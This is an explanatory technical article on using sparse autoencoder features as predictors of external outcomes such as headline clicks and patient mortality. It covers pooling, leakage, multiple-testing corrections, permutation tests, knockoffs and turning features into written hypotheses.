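# Using sparse autoencoder features as predictors of external outcomes: methods, validation and pitfalls

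## What it means for a feature to predict an outcome

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts the internal numbers of a larger model into a long list of mostly zeros. Each entry in the list is a feature, and many features are active only on inputs that share something a person can name, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or passages in Arabic. Early versions worked directly on images, and researchers later applied the method to language models to study what they represent. Some now use the same features to predict external outcomes, which are quantities measured outside the model, such as which of two headlines drew more clicks, how a stock moved, or whether a hospital patient died.

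Findings tend to be stated briefly, as in "surprise predicts clicks". Such a statement can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of such a list and its activation as that coordinate's value on a given input. The whole list is the model's representation of the token, and it is called dense because almost none of its numbers are zero.

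A neuron usually stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If that neuron's activation went up with clicks, we couldn't tell from the activation which of the four was responsible. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data with sparse concepts, meaning that few were present in any one input.

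Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colour. In their example, two neurons represent three colours, whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). Every mixture of the three is a point in the plane, but different mixtures can share a point. A dark red (one third red alone) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) are both at (1/3, 0). The ambiguity disappears if mixtures of all three colours are ruled out. SAEs rely on a similar assumption, that a headline touches on very few of the things it could, so a search restricted to explanations with few features has some hope of finding the right ones.

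### Encoding and decoding

Write x for the dense representation of one token and z for its list of feature values. In the form that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe as common, the encoder is

z = ReLU(TopK(Wₑ(x − b) + c))

and the decoder, if it adds back the same b that the encoder subtracts, is

x̂ = Vz + b.

The vector b centres the input. The matrix Wₑ has one row per feature, so multiplying by it gives each feature a score, which c then shifts up or down. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Each column of V is the direction that one feature contributes, so x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts b, Wₑ, c and V to reduce the average reconstruction loss over a large collection of activations, where the loss ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between x and x̂. The resulting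 set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

As a small worked example, let the directions of the three colours be the rows of Wₑ and the columns of V, set b and c to zero, and let K be 2. For x = (0.8, 0.2), the scores are 0.80 for red, −0.23 for green and −0.57 for blue. TopK keeps red and green, ReLU sets the negative green score to zero, and z = (0.8, 0, 0). The decoder returns (0.8, 0), so the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Coefficients of roughly 0.92 for red and 0.23 for green would reconstruct x exactly, but this encoder does not produce them.

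Real dictionaries differ from the toy example mostly in size. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, and found that ReLU has almost no effect at such sizes because the top K scores are nearly always positive. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 6,144 features, with 8 active at a time. Some SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, replace TopK with a loss penalty on the size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Reconstruction is imperfect in all of these cases. The three dictionaries that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

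This loss doesn't include the outcome. An SAE keeps whatever helps reconstruct x, whether or not it relates to clicks, and may discard information that would help predict them. Peng and colleagues make the related point that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original. So when features predict an outcome better than the dense representation does, the improvement can't come from extra information. It can come from presenting the same information in a form that is easier to use in a simple regression.

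### The feature table

An SAE on a language model's layer gives each feature a value at every token, but an outcome such as clicks has one value per headline. Pooling combines each feature's values over all the tokens of an input into one number, which can then be compared with the outcome. Different pooling methods can rank features differently. Suppose that in a ten-token headline, feature A has the value 4.0 on one token and zero elsewhere, and feature B has the value 0.6 on all ten. A is higher under the maximum (4.0 to 0.6), but B is higher under the mean (0.6 to 0.4) and the sum (6.0 to 4.0). Maximum pooling suits a concept that one word can establish, while mean pooling suits something more like tone.

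All of these pooling methods are in use. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the maximum. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, take the sum and report that the choice of pooling has a significant effect on accuracy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the mean with using only the final token. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, pool over patient records. Their model reads a hospital record as a sequence of coded events (a lab result, a drug, a diagnosis), the SAE turns each event into 3,072 feature values, and the mean over all events gives one row per patient. A sum tends to grow with the number of tokens, and a maximum can never fall as a text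 gets longer, so a pooled feature can act as a proxy for length. Sainsbury and colleagues include sequence length on its own among their baselines, the simpler predictors that features have to outperform.

With invented numbers, three rows of the finished table might look like this.

| Headline | "surprise" | "asks a question" | "cats" | Clicks per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She opened the box and gasped | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
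| Would you adopt a three-legged cat? | 0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 11 |
| The shocking truth about this cat | 0.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 16 |

Many studies then threshold the values, replacing anything above zero with 1, so that each column records only whether the feature was active. This makes the table easy to read but discards how strongly each feature was active. The 3.1 and the 0.2 in the "surprise" column both become 1, although Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations match a feature's apparent meaning less well than strong ones (their Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks). One remedy is a higher cut-off, such as the one used by Gallifant and colleagues, who count a feature as present only if its summed value exceeds 1.

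The last step is ordinary regression. For an outcome on a numerical scale, linear regression predicts

y = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ,

with one coefficient β per feature. For a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression puts the same sum s through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns it into a probability. Since the table may have thousands of columns, researchers often add a penalty on the size of the coefficients that sets most of them to exactly zero. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, tune the penalty until exactly as many features survive as they want hypotheses, 20 in their work on headlines. Such a penalty treats features fairly only if they are on similar scales, and raw maxima can differ by several orders of magnitude. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore divides each feature by its root-mean-square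 value, without subtracting the mean, so that zeros stay zero.

### Scoring the prediction

A regression with hundreds of coefficients can fit almost any outcome in the data it was fitted to, and among thousands of features, some will correlate with any outcome by chance. Predictions therefore need to be scored on held-out data, meaning rows not used to choose the features or fit the coefficients. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual score is the AUC, which is the probability that the prediction ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

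Testing on held-out data does not protect against leakage, in which the predictor receives information that would be unavailable at the time of a real prediction or that already contains the outcome. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted death from hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records. Their features reached an AUC of 0.997 using complete stays, but 0.836 using only the first 48 hours. The complete records include comfort-care orders and withdrawal of treatment, which are near-certain signs that the patient will die. Duplicates can also cause leakage. The same headline sometimes ran in several of the experiments behind the click data, so Movva and colleagues had to make sure that no headline appeared in both the training and the held-out rows.

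### Two kinds of dictionary

The SAEs discussed so far are trained on activations from a layer inside a model. Movva and colleagues instead train theirs on embeddings of the headlines in their own study. An embedding model, of the kind used for purposes such as search, turns each headline into a single list of 1,536 numbers. Each headline has only one list, so no pooling is needed. The dictionary is small, with 288 features, fewer than the numbers in each embedding, and it describes how these headlines differ from one another.

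Jiang and colleagues use an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on activations from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The training text was chat conversations, but the SAE can be applied to any text without retraining. They state that they are interpreting the data rather than the model. Llama only processes the text, which can come from a person or another model. If GPT-5 wrote the text, the features show how Llama represents it but don't show how GPT-5 produced it.

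A dictionary trained on embeddings can show little about a model beyond the fact that the embedding contains some piece of information, because the embedding is the end of the computation. A dictionary trained on an internal layer shows what information the model holds partway through. Because more layers follow, a researcher can change a feature's value there, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes.

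### Four claims about one feature

One of the features that Movva and colleagues found to predict clicks has the description "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared". We will call it the surprise feature.

The weakest claim is association, meaning that headlines on which the feature is active draw more clicks than other headlines. Finding this difference in held-out data would support the claim. The reported AUC for surprise is 0.56, modestly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. A confound, a variable related to both the feature and the outcome, could explain an association of this size. For example, topic is a confound if headlines about videos often mention surprise and people click on videos. Comparing headlines written for the same article removes much of this confounding, though other differences in wording remain.

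A feature has incremental predictive value if it improves on predictions made from variables already known, such as a headline's length, topic and vocabulary. The evidence for this is that a regression on the known variables plus the feature outperforms one on the known variables alone, on the same held-out rows. Movva and colleagues made this comparison for a group of 15 hypotheses, including one about surprise. Five hypotheses from an earlier study gave an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 raised it to 0.70. The result depends on the baseline. A feature that adds a lot to word counts might add nothing if the baseline is a language model's answer to whether the headline expresses surprise.

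Neither result shows that "surprise" is the right description of the feature. A language model wrote the description after looking at examples, and it may have picked out the wrong property. To test the description, a person or a model can mark new headlines for surprise without seeing the feature's values. The description is supported if the values tend to be high on the marked headlines and low on the rest. Both conditions matter because a description can cover the active cases and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scored well under a measure that mostly rewarded covering the active cases. The label "surprise" has a similar weakness, since it would also fit another feature found in the same headline study, described as "a surprising or unexpected action or outcome".

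The 0.56 is strictly a score for the feature's description, because a language model marked whether each held-out headline fitted the description, and the prediction used those marks. Peng and colleagues regard this as a strength, since once a concept has a name, anyone can annotate texts for it directly, without the activations. An imprecise feature can still lead to a sound finding about headlines, but it would be a poor basis for a finding about the model.

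The strongest claim about the model is that the concept of surprise helps produce its output. Researchers can test this by changing the feature's value inside the model and checking whether the output shifts as the description implies. When Templeton and colleagues set their Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. The surprise feature can't be tested this way as it stands, because it comes from an embedding, which isn't followed by any generated text to check. A researcher would first have to find a counterpart in a language model's layers. Even a clear result there would only show how that model writes, and people might click on headlines that express surprise for other reasons.

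## Statistical theory: choosing features and testing them

Among an SAE's thousands of features, the ones that a researcher is most likely to keep include those that did well by luck.

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, independent of one another and unrelated to the outcome. If each is tested at the usual 0.05 level, about 5% of them, or 819, will falsely appear to predict the outcome. With 1,000 texts, the correlation between one such feature and the outcome has a standard error of about 0.032 (1/√1,000), so any correlation above 0.062 or below −0.062 counts as significant. The largest of the 16,384 chance correlations is usually about 0.13 in absolute value, a little over four standard errors from zero, but the same feature's correlation on a new set of texts will be about zero.

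Noise features seem even more predictive when combined. A regression on the 20 most correlated ones would appear to explain about a fifth of the outcome's variance in those 1,000 texts, but would explain none in new texts. Real features overlap, so the number of false positives varies more from study to study, but its average is still 819.

False positives are a problem even when some associations are real. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example in which an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 features. Even if tests at the 0.05 level detect all 100, about 495 of the other 9,900 will also be significant by chance, so about 83% of the findings will be false.

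### Separate data for selection and testing

Testing features on held-out data is the most general remedy, because chance patterns in the rows used to choose the features don't carry over to separate rows. In forecasting, the selection data must also come from before the test period, so the ranking of features can't use later years.

A researcher can easily make the mistake of ranking the features on all 1,000 texts before splitting the texts to fit and score a regression. The held-out score is then no longer a fair test, because the held-out texts were also used to choose the features. The noise feature with a correlation of 0.13 in the full data will have a correlation of about 0.13 in each half, so the held-out half will appear to confirm the correlation.

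Splitting also leaves fewer texts for each task. *Machine-Learning Tests for Effects on Multiple Outcomes* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Spiess, 2019) describes cross-validation as a way to recover some of the loss. The researcher divides the data into, say, five folds, fits a model on four and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until every text has one prediction from a model that wasn't fitted on it. The researcher has to select features again within each round. Since the rounds may select different features, the final score evaluates the whole procedure rather than any single list of features.

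### Selection with the lasso

The penalised regression from the previous section is known as the lasso. For a numerical outcome, it chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where n is the number of texts, zᵢⱼ is the value of feature j on text i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single feature, and both feature and outcome scaled to unit variance, the solution is simple. If their correlation r is larger than λ, the coefficient is r − λ; if r is below −λ, it is r + λ; anything in between gives exactly zero. With λ at 0.05, a correlation of 0.20 becomes a coefficient of 0.15, and a correlation of 0.04 drops out. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would shrink the small one without ever removing it.

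The lasso's choice among correlated features is close to arbitrary. If two columns were identical, any division of the coefficient between them (with matching signs) would give the same fit and the same penalty. The choice between near-duplicates is also unstable. If two features correlate at 0.95 with each other, and at 0.110 and 0.108 with the outcome, a lasso with λ at 0.08 gives the first a coefficient of 0.03 and the second zero. Yet with 1,000 texts, the difference between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.01, five times the gap of 0.002, so another sample could easily reverse the result. SAE dictionaries often contain several versions of one concept, like the two "surprise" features in the headline study, so a feature's absence from a lasso list is weak evidence that it is unrelated to the outcome.

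Movva and colleagues tune the penalty until 20 features remain, a procedure that would select 20 features even from pure noise. Selection therefore doesn't test whether a feature predicts the outcome, and the evidence has to come from their next step, which uses held-out headlines.

### Corrections for many tests

With m tests, the Bonferroni correction counts a feature as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/m. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05, however the features depend on one another. For 16,384 features, the cut-off is about 0.000003, and a feature needs a correlation of about 0.148 in 1,000 texts to meet it. The lucky feature at 0.13 fails, but so do most features with weak, real correlations. A feature with a true correlation of 0.10 would pass in only about one study in fifteen.

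Splitting the data doesn't necessarily help here. A researcher who picks the best 20 features on 500 texts has to correct for only 20 tests on the other 500, so the required correlation falls to about 0.135. But a feature needs a correlation of about 0.14 in the selection half to reach the top 20, and one with a true correlation of 0.10 meets both thresholds only about 3% of the time. Splitting does have the advantage of working with any selection method, including a lasso or a person reading examples.

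The Bonferroni correction also doesn't account for overlap between features. If all 16,384 columns were copies of one feature, a single test at 0.05 would be enough, but the correction would still divide 0.05 by 16,384. Holm's stepwise version compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This is somewhat more powerful, but Ludwig and colleagues point out that it is still conservative because it doesn't account for the correlation between tests either.

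A researcher who wants a list of leads may be willing to accept a few errors. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all findings,

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of features selected and V is the number of those that are false. The standard way to keep it below a target q is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one in the order that is no larger than its rank times q/m, and select every feature up to that point. If 100 of the 16,384 features pass with q at 0.1, the effective cut-off is about 0.0006, 200 times as lenient as Bonferroni's.

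The usual proof of FDR control requires the tests to be independent or dependent in particular ways, and Carlson argues that the dependence among SAE features is too complicated to assume this. The FDR is also an average over hypothetical repetitions of a study, so a low FDR does not guarantee that a particular study has a low proportion of false discoveries. For example, a method that made no false discoveries in 90% of studies and only false discoveries in the other 10% would have an FDR of 0.1.

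### Shuffling the outcome

A permutation test needs no formula for how the features depend on one another. The researcher leaves the feature table alone, shuffles the outcome column so that each text receives another text's outcome, reruns the analysis and records the score. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real data) / (B + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001. (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the same formula to compare a real network with randomised ones, which tests the model in place of the outcome.)

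Ludwig and colleagues developed their version for randomised trials that measure many outcomes. They reverse the usual regression and use the outcomes to predict who received the treatment. Predicting clicks from features has the same structure. With a single held-out set, the researcher shuffles only the held-out rows and doesn't refit the model. With cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the rows and refits every fold each time, so five folds and 999 shuffles take about 5,000 fits. Ludwig and colleagues show that in both designs, a test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive exactly 5% of the time, at any sample size and with any prediction algorithm.

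The permutation test's guarantee holds only if the researcher repeats every step that used the outcome after each shuffle. Suppose a researcher picks the 20 best noise features using the real outcomes, then refits only the final regression after each shuffle. The regression will explain about 20% of the variance in the real data and about 2% in the shuffled data, so the p-value will be tiny even though the features don't predict the outcome. Repeating the selection after each shuffle removes the discrepancy. The rows must also be interchangeable. If several headlines compete within one experiment, the researcher should shuffle outcomes only within that experiment.

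A single score shows only whether the table as a whole predicts the outcome. To judge individual features, the researcher can record the largest correlation in the table after each shuffle of the outcomes and use the 95th percentile of those maxima as the cut-off. In the running example, this gives about 0.147, almost the same as the Bonferroni cut-off, because the features are independent. When features overlap, the cut-off is lower because shuffling the outcomes preserves the overlap.

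### Carlson's procedure

Carlson, a Harvard economist, builds a complete testing procedure around SAE features (latest draft September 2026). It is designed for data such as open-ended survey answers, where a study may have a few hundred texts and 10,000 features. The dictionary comes from an SAE that other researchers trained on other text, so nobody can have adapted it to the study. Carlson records only whether each feature was active anywhere in a text, drops features that are never active in the sample, and doesn't filter the rest by how well they predict anything.

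Each remaining feature has its own null hypothesis. In an experiment where half the participants read a message, the null hypothesis for feature j is that the message makes no difference to the share of answers in which the feature is active. For other data, one can regress the feature on the variable of interest and a few controls, then test the coefficient on that variable. Because each feature has a separate regression, two overlapping features can both pass, whereas a lasso might keep only one. Several findings may therefore reflect the same difference between the texts.

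The procedure limits the k-familywise error rate, the probability of making k or more false findings. Bonferroni controls this rate for k = 1. With k = 5 and a level of 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance of five or more false findings, so if 17 features pass, a researcher can be fairly confident that at least 13 are real.

Carlson uses a bootstrap to find the cut-off by simulating how large the test statistics would get by chance. The estimate for feature j is the mean X̄ⱼ of the contributions Xᵢⱼ from each text i. For example, in an experiment with equal groups, Xᵢⱼ is 0 if the feature is inactive in the text. If the feature is active, Xᵢⱼ is 2 for a treated text and −2 for an untreated one. The test statistic is √n X̄ⱼ divided by the standard deviation σⱼ of the contributions. The bootstrap has these steps:

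1. Draw a random number ξᵢ for each text from a standard normal distribution.
2. For every feature, compute (1/√n) Σᵢ ξᵢ(Xᵢⱼ − X̄ⱼ)/σⱼ. Subtracting the mean removes any real effect, and using the same ξᵢ for all of a text's features preserves the correlations between them.
3. Record the k-th largest of these values, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat many times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.
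5. Select every feature whose real statistic exceeds the cut-off.

In the running example, raising k from 1 to 5 lowers the required correlation from about 0.15 to about 0.12. The lucky feature at 0.13 would now usually pass, and on average about two noise features would. That is the agreed cost of finding more real ones. (In one experiment that Carlson reanalysed, 97 features passed a Bonferroni correction, 106 passed the bootstrap with k at 1, and 162 with k at 5.)

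The step-down part, which Carlson takes from earlier work by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf, can find more features after the first step. If fewer than k features pass, the procedure stops. Otherwise it recomputes the cut-off from the features that have not yet passed, plus k − 1 of those that have, because up to k − 1 of the findings may be false. The strict version tries every possible set of k − 1 findings and uses the highest cut-off, while a faster version adds back only the k − 1 weakest. Any remaining feature above the new cut-off passes, and the process repeats until no more do. When 100 features out of 16,384 pass at the first step, the later steps will change very little.

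Carlson can test 16,384 features on 1,000 texts because the method never fits the features jointly or inverts their covariance matrix. An ordinary regression on that many features would have no unique solution with so few rows. Each of Carlson's tests concerns one average, and the bootstrap only has to reproduce the distribution of the k-th largest of these averages. Recent central limit theorems show that it does so in large samples, provided that k stays fixed and B² log⁵(pn)/n shrinks towards zero, where p is the number of features and B bounds how extreme the contributions can be. Because p enters only through its logarithm, it can grow far faster than n.

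Those theorems describe a limit that actual studies are some way from reaching. With B at 1, 16,384 features and 1,000 texts, the expression that should be close to zero is about 1,260. The procedure may still work, since such conditions are often much stricter than necessary, but the theory alone doesn't guarantee that it will in a study of this size. The proofs also assume that no feature's variance is too close to zero, which is a poor fit for a feature active on two texts out of 1,000.

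Carlson therefore recommends a placebo check. The researcher randomly assigns texts to imaginary treatment groups, so that any finding must be false, and increases k until clearly too many features pass. In one of the reanalysed experiments, this happened only when k exceeded 1,700, which is reassuring for that dataset.

A researcher can also use this result to limit the share of findings that are false. If 100 features pass with k set to 5, then with 95% confidence at most four are false. The researcher could then add the six next-strongest features. Even if all six were false, there would be at most 10 false findings among the 106, or 9.4%, with the same confidence. Unlike an FDR of 0.1, this limit applies to the individual study with a stated probability.

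### Knockoffs

Another approach is to compare each feature with a knockoff, an artificial column that imitates the feature's relationships with all the other features and is generated without using the outcome. If the real feature predicts the outcome no better than its knockoff, there is little reason to select it. In the model-X version, the researcher needs to know how the features are distributed but not how the outcome depends on them.

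Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to SAE features in November 2025. The features came from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and the outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences, generated a knockoff for each, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 columns. Each feature's score was

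Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.

If a feature adds nothing to the others, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a score below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have a score above t. The method picks the smallest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

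With q at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, which implies that at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious, but the second claim doesn't follow. A feature's failure to pass may only mean that it was too weak to detect, or that the lasso assigned its coefficient to a near-duplicate. The paper also reports that the average score of the selected features was 5.4 times the average magnitude of the rejected features' scores, but selecting on the score guarantees a gap of this sort. Its 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used in fitting. And because the analysis compares each feature only with the other 511, a selected feature may be a proxy for one of the 32,256 left out.

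The way Enkhbayar constructs the knockoffs may have reduced the test's power. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) explains that a knockoff should be as weakly correlated with its original as possible, because otherwise the two are hard to distinguish in a regression. Enkhbayar uses a single setting for all features, limited by the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. When features are highly correlated, this eigenvalue is close to zero and the knockoffs are nearly copies of the originals.

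### Are Gaussian knockoffs suitable for sparse features?

The larger worry is that Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs as though the features followed a multivariate Gaussian distribution, but SAE features don't. For example, a feature might be 1 on 5% of sentences and 0 on the rest. A Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance would be negative about 41% of the time, but SAE features are never negative. Matching the covariances also doesn't reproduce patterns such as two features that are active only when a third is.

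The guarantee on false discoveries assumes that the features' distribution is exactly right. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove that errors in estimating this distribution raise the FDR in proportion to their size, so small errors do little harm. This result supports treating sparse features as Gaussian only if the resulting error is small.

The closest test comes from *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), which proposes a neural network for generating better copies. One of its simulations has 100 variables. In each row, a random 30 share a single value and the other 70 are zero. Knockoffs that matched only the covariances failed to keep the FDR below the target of 0.1. They also failed with heavy-tailed variables, but they succeeded with simulated gene variants coded 0, 1 or 2 and with a mixture of three Gaussians, so non-Gaussian data doesn't in itself make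 them fail. In *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), fitting a single Gaussian to data that it described badly led to an FDR of 0.56. The false discoveries were mostly features that had no effect themselves but were correlated with features that did, which is common in SAE dictionaries.

Studies of gut bacteria face a similar problem, because most species are absent from most samples. Tang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *ZIPG-SK*, consider standard knockoffs less suitable for such skewed counts and generate theirs from a distribution with extra zeros. But *Nonparametric Bayesian Knockoff Generators for Feature Selection Under Complex Data Structure* (2021) found that Gaussian knockoffs controlled false discoveries best in its simulated bacterial data, better than the more flexible method it proposes. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) gives conditions under which knockoffs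 generated from an approximate distribution, such as a Gaussian one, still control the false discovery rate in large samples.

Gaussian knockoffs can work on features that are mostly zero, but it isn't safe to assume they do. Enkhbayar chose 512 features by average activation, which favours features that are often active, so they are probably an easier case than the rest of the dictionary. Seven of the ten highest-scoring ones were active on more than half the sentences. Still, the paper reports no check of the Gaussian assumption, so the 10% limit on false discoveries is unconfirmed.

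*Deep Knockoffs* describes a check that would suit this case well. The analyst keeps the real feature table, picks some features at random, and generates an artificial outcome from those alone. The analyst then runs the knockoff procedure and calculates the share of selected features that had no part in the outcome. If that share averages below 10% over many repetitions, the Gaussian approximation is adequate for that table and that kind of outcome. The check needs no new texts or further runs of the language model.

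### Confounded associations

All of these methods guard against chance associations, so they don't rule out confounding. Suppose longer texts get more clicks and a pooled feature partly tracks length. If length correlates at 0.5 with the feature and at 0.4 with clicks, the feature will correlate at 0.20 with clicks with no other connection between them. The correlation will be about 0.20 on new texts too. It exceeds the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.148 and passes both the shuffling test and Carlson's bootstrap, and more data would only make it more significant.

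Adding length to the regression would bring the feature's coefficient down to about zero. Carlson's procedure allows such controls, and a knockoff analysis can include length as another column, but the researcher must have thought of length and measured it. Likewise, neither method catches leakage that the researcher hasn't thought of and measured. Corrected tests also don't show what effect changing the feature inside the model would have. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that statistics computed from observed activations and outputs generally can't determine even the direction of that effect.

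## Observational studies of text: from predictive features to stated hypotheses

A hypothesis such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks" is more useful to an editor than the finding that feature 212 predicts clicks, because people can check it on new headlines, argue about it and relate it to earlier research. But the wording may misdescribe the feature, and a regression on the feature's values won't reveal the mistake. Movva and colleagues designed their method, HypotheSAEs, to test the written hypothesis in its final step.

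### From feature to sentence

Movva and colleagues first train an SAE on embeddings of the texts. For the headlines, they trained two SAEs, with 256 and 32 features, and concatenated their features. A large SAE tends to split a general concept, such as prices, into narrow ones, such as cheap cocktails at happy hour, while the smaller SAE keeps the general concept available. A lasso then selects 20 features that predict the outcome.

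To describe each selected feature, GPT-4o is given ten texts on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and is asked to name a concept that is present in the first ten and absent from the others. The researchers do this three times with different examples, producing three candidate descriptions. They then have a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, mark whether each description applies to each of 200 texts, half with strong activation and half with weak, and keep the description whose yes-or-no marks best match the feature's activations.

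In the final step, GPT-4o-mini marks whether each of the 20 descriptions applies to each held-out text, and a regression predicts the outcome from those marks alone.

The regression contains no feature values, so the researchers could delete the SAE at this point without changing the result. Suppose GPT-4o had wrongly described the surprise feature as "mentions animals". The marks would then record which headlines mention animals, and the hypothesis would fail unless mentioning animals predicted clicks, even if the feature itself predicted clicks well. If mentioning animals did predict clicks, the hypothesis would pass, and it would be true of headlines but would still misdescribe the feature.

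The wording of a feature's description can affect how well it predicts an outcome. For one feature from Yelp restaurant reviews, marks based on the description "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variance in held-out ratings. Marks based on another candidate description, which referred more generally to management responding to a complaint, explained a non-significant 0.3%.

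### How much a description can lose

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power a description can lose. Let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1, and let D be 1 if a text fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. The separation score is the difference in average outcome between the two groups, ignoring its sign:

S(description) = |E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]|.

S(feature) is the same quantity with Z in place of D, where Z is 1 if the feature is active. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of active texts that fit the description. The fidelity term is

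δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[D = 0], Pr[Z = 0]),

so a smaller δ means a more faithful description. The result is that

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ.

For a worked example, take 1,000 texts, with the feature active on 5% of them and the concept present in 6%.

| | Fits the description | Doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Feature inactive | 12 | 938 | 950 |
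| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is 48/60, or 0.80, and recall is 48/50, or 0.96. The fidelity term is therefore 0.20/0.94, or about 0.21. If the feature's separation score is 0.30, the guaranteed minimum for the description's score is only about 0.09.

Most of the 0.21 comes from the 12 texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. They make up a fifth of the 60, and their outcomes could differ from those of the other 48 by as much as 1, which would move the average of the 60 by 0.20. Dividing by 0.94 accounts for a small shift in the average of the remaining 940 texts.

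A loss of this size is possible but unusual. A loss nearly this large occurs if all 50 active texts have an outcome of 1, the inactive ones average 0.70, and the 12 extra texts all have an outcome of 0. Texts that fit the description then average 0.80, and those that don't average 0.71. If instead the active texts average 0.5, the inactive ones average 0.2, and the misplaced texts are typical of their groups, the description's score is 0.24.

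The guarantee is too weak to certify most real hypotheses. For a feature with a separation of 0.16, the bound is above zero only if the description's precision and recall are at least about 0.85. The theorem is a reason to look for predictive features and then describe them faithfully, but the evidence for any one hypothesis still has to come from the held-out marks.

### Measuring and improving fidelity

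Movva and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). To test whether choosing descriptions by fidelity helps, they generated ten descriptions for each of 20 Yelp features and compared the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best descriptions and 0.53 for the worst. Together, the best descriptions explained 76% of the variance in held-out ratings, compared with 61% for the worst. The higher-scoring description was also the better predictor for 17 of the 20 features.

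These F1 scores can't be used directly in the bound, because half of the texts in the check are strongly active, whereas a feature may be active on only 5% of the collection. The description in the table wrongly fits 12 of 950 inactive texts. On a sample of 100 active texts and 100 random inactive ones, its precision would be about 0.99 instead of 0.80. The balanced sample therefore makes the check easier, but Movva and colleagues also use weakly active texts as their negative examples, which makes it harder.

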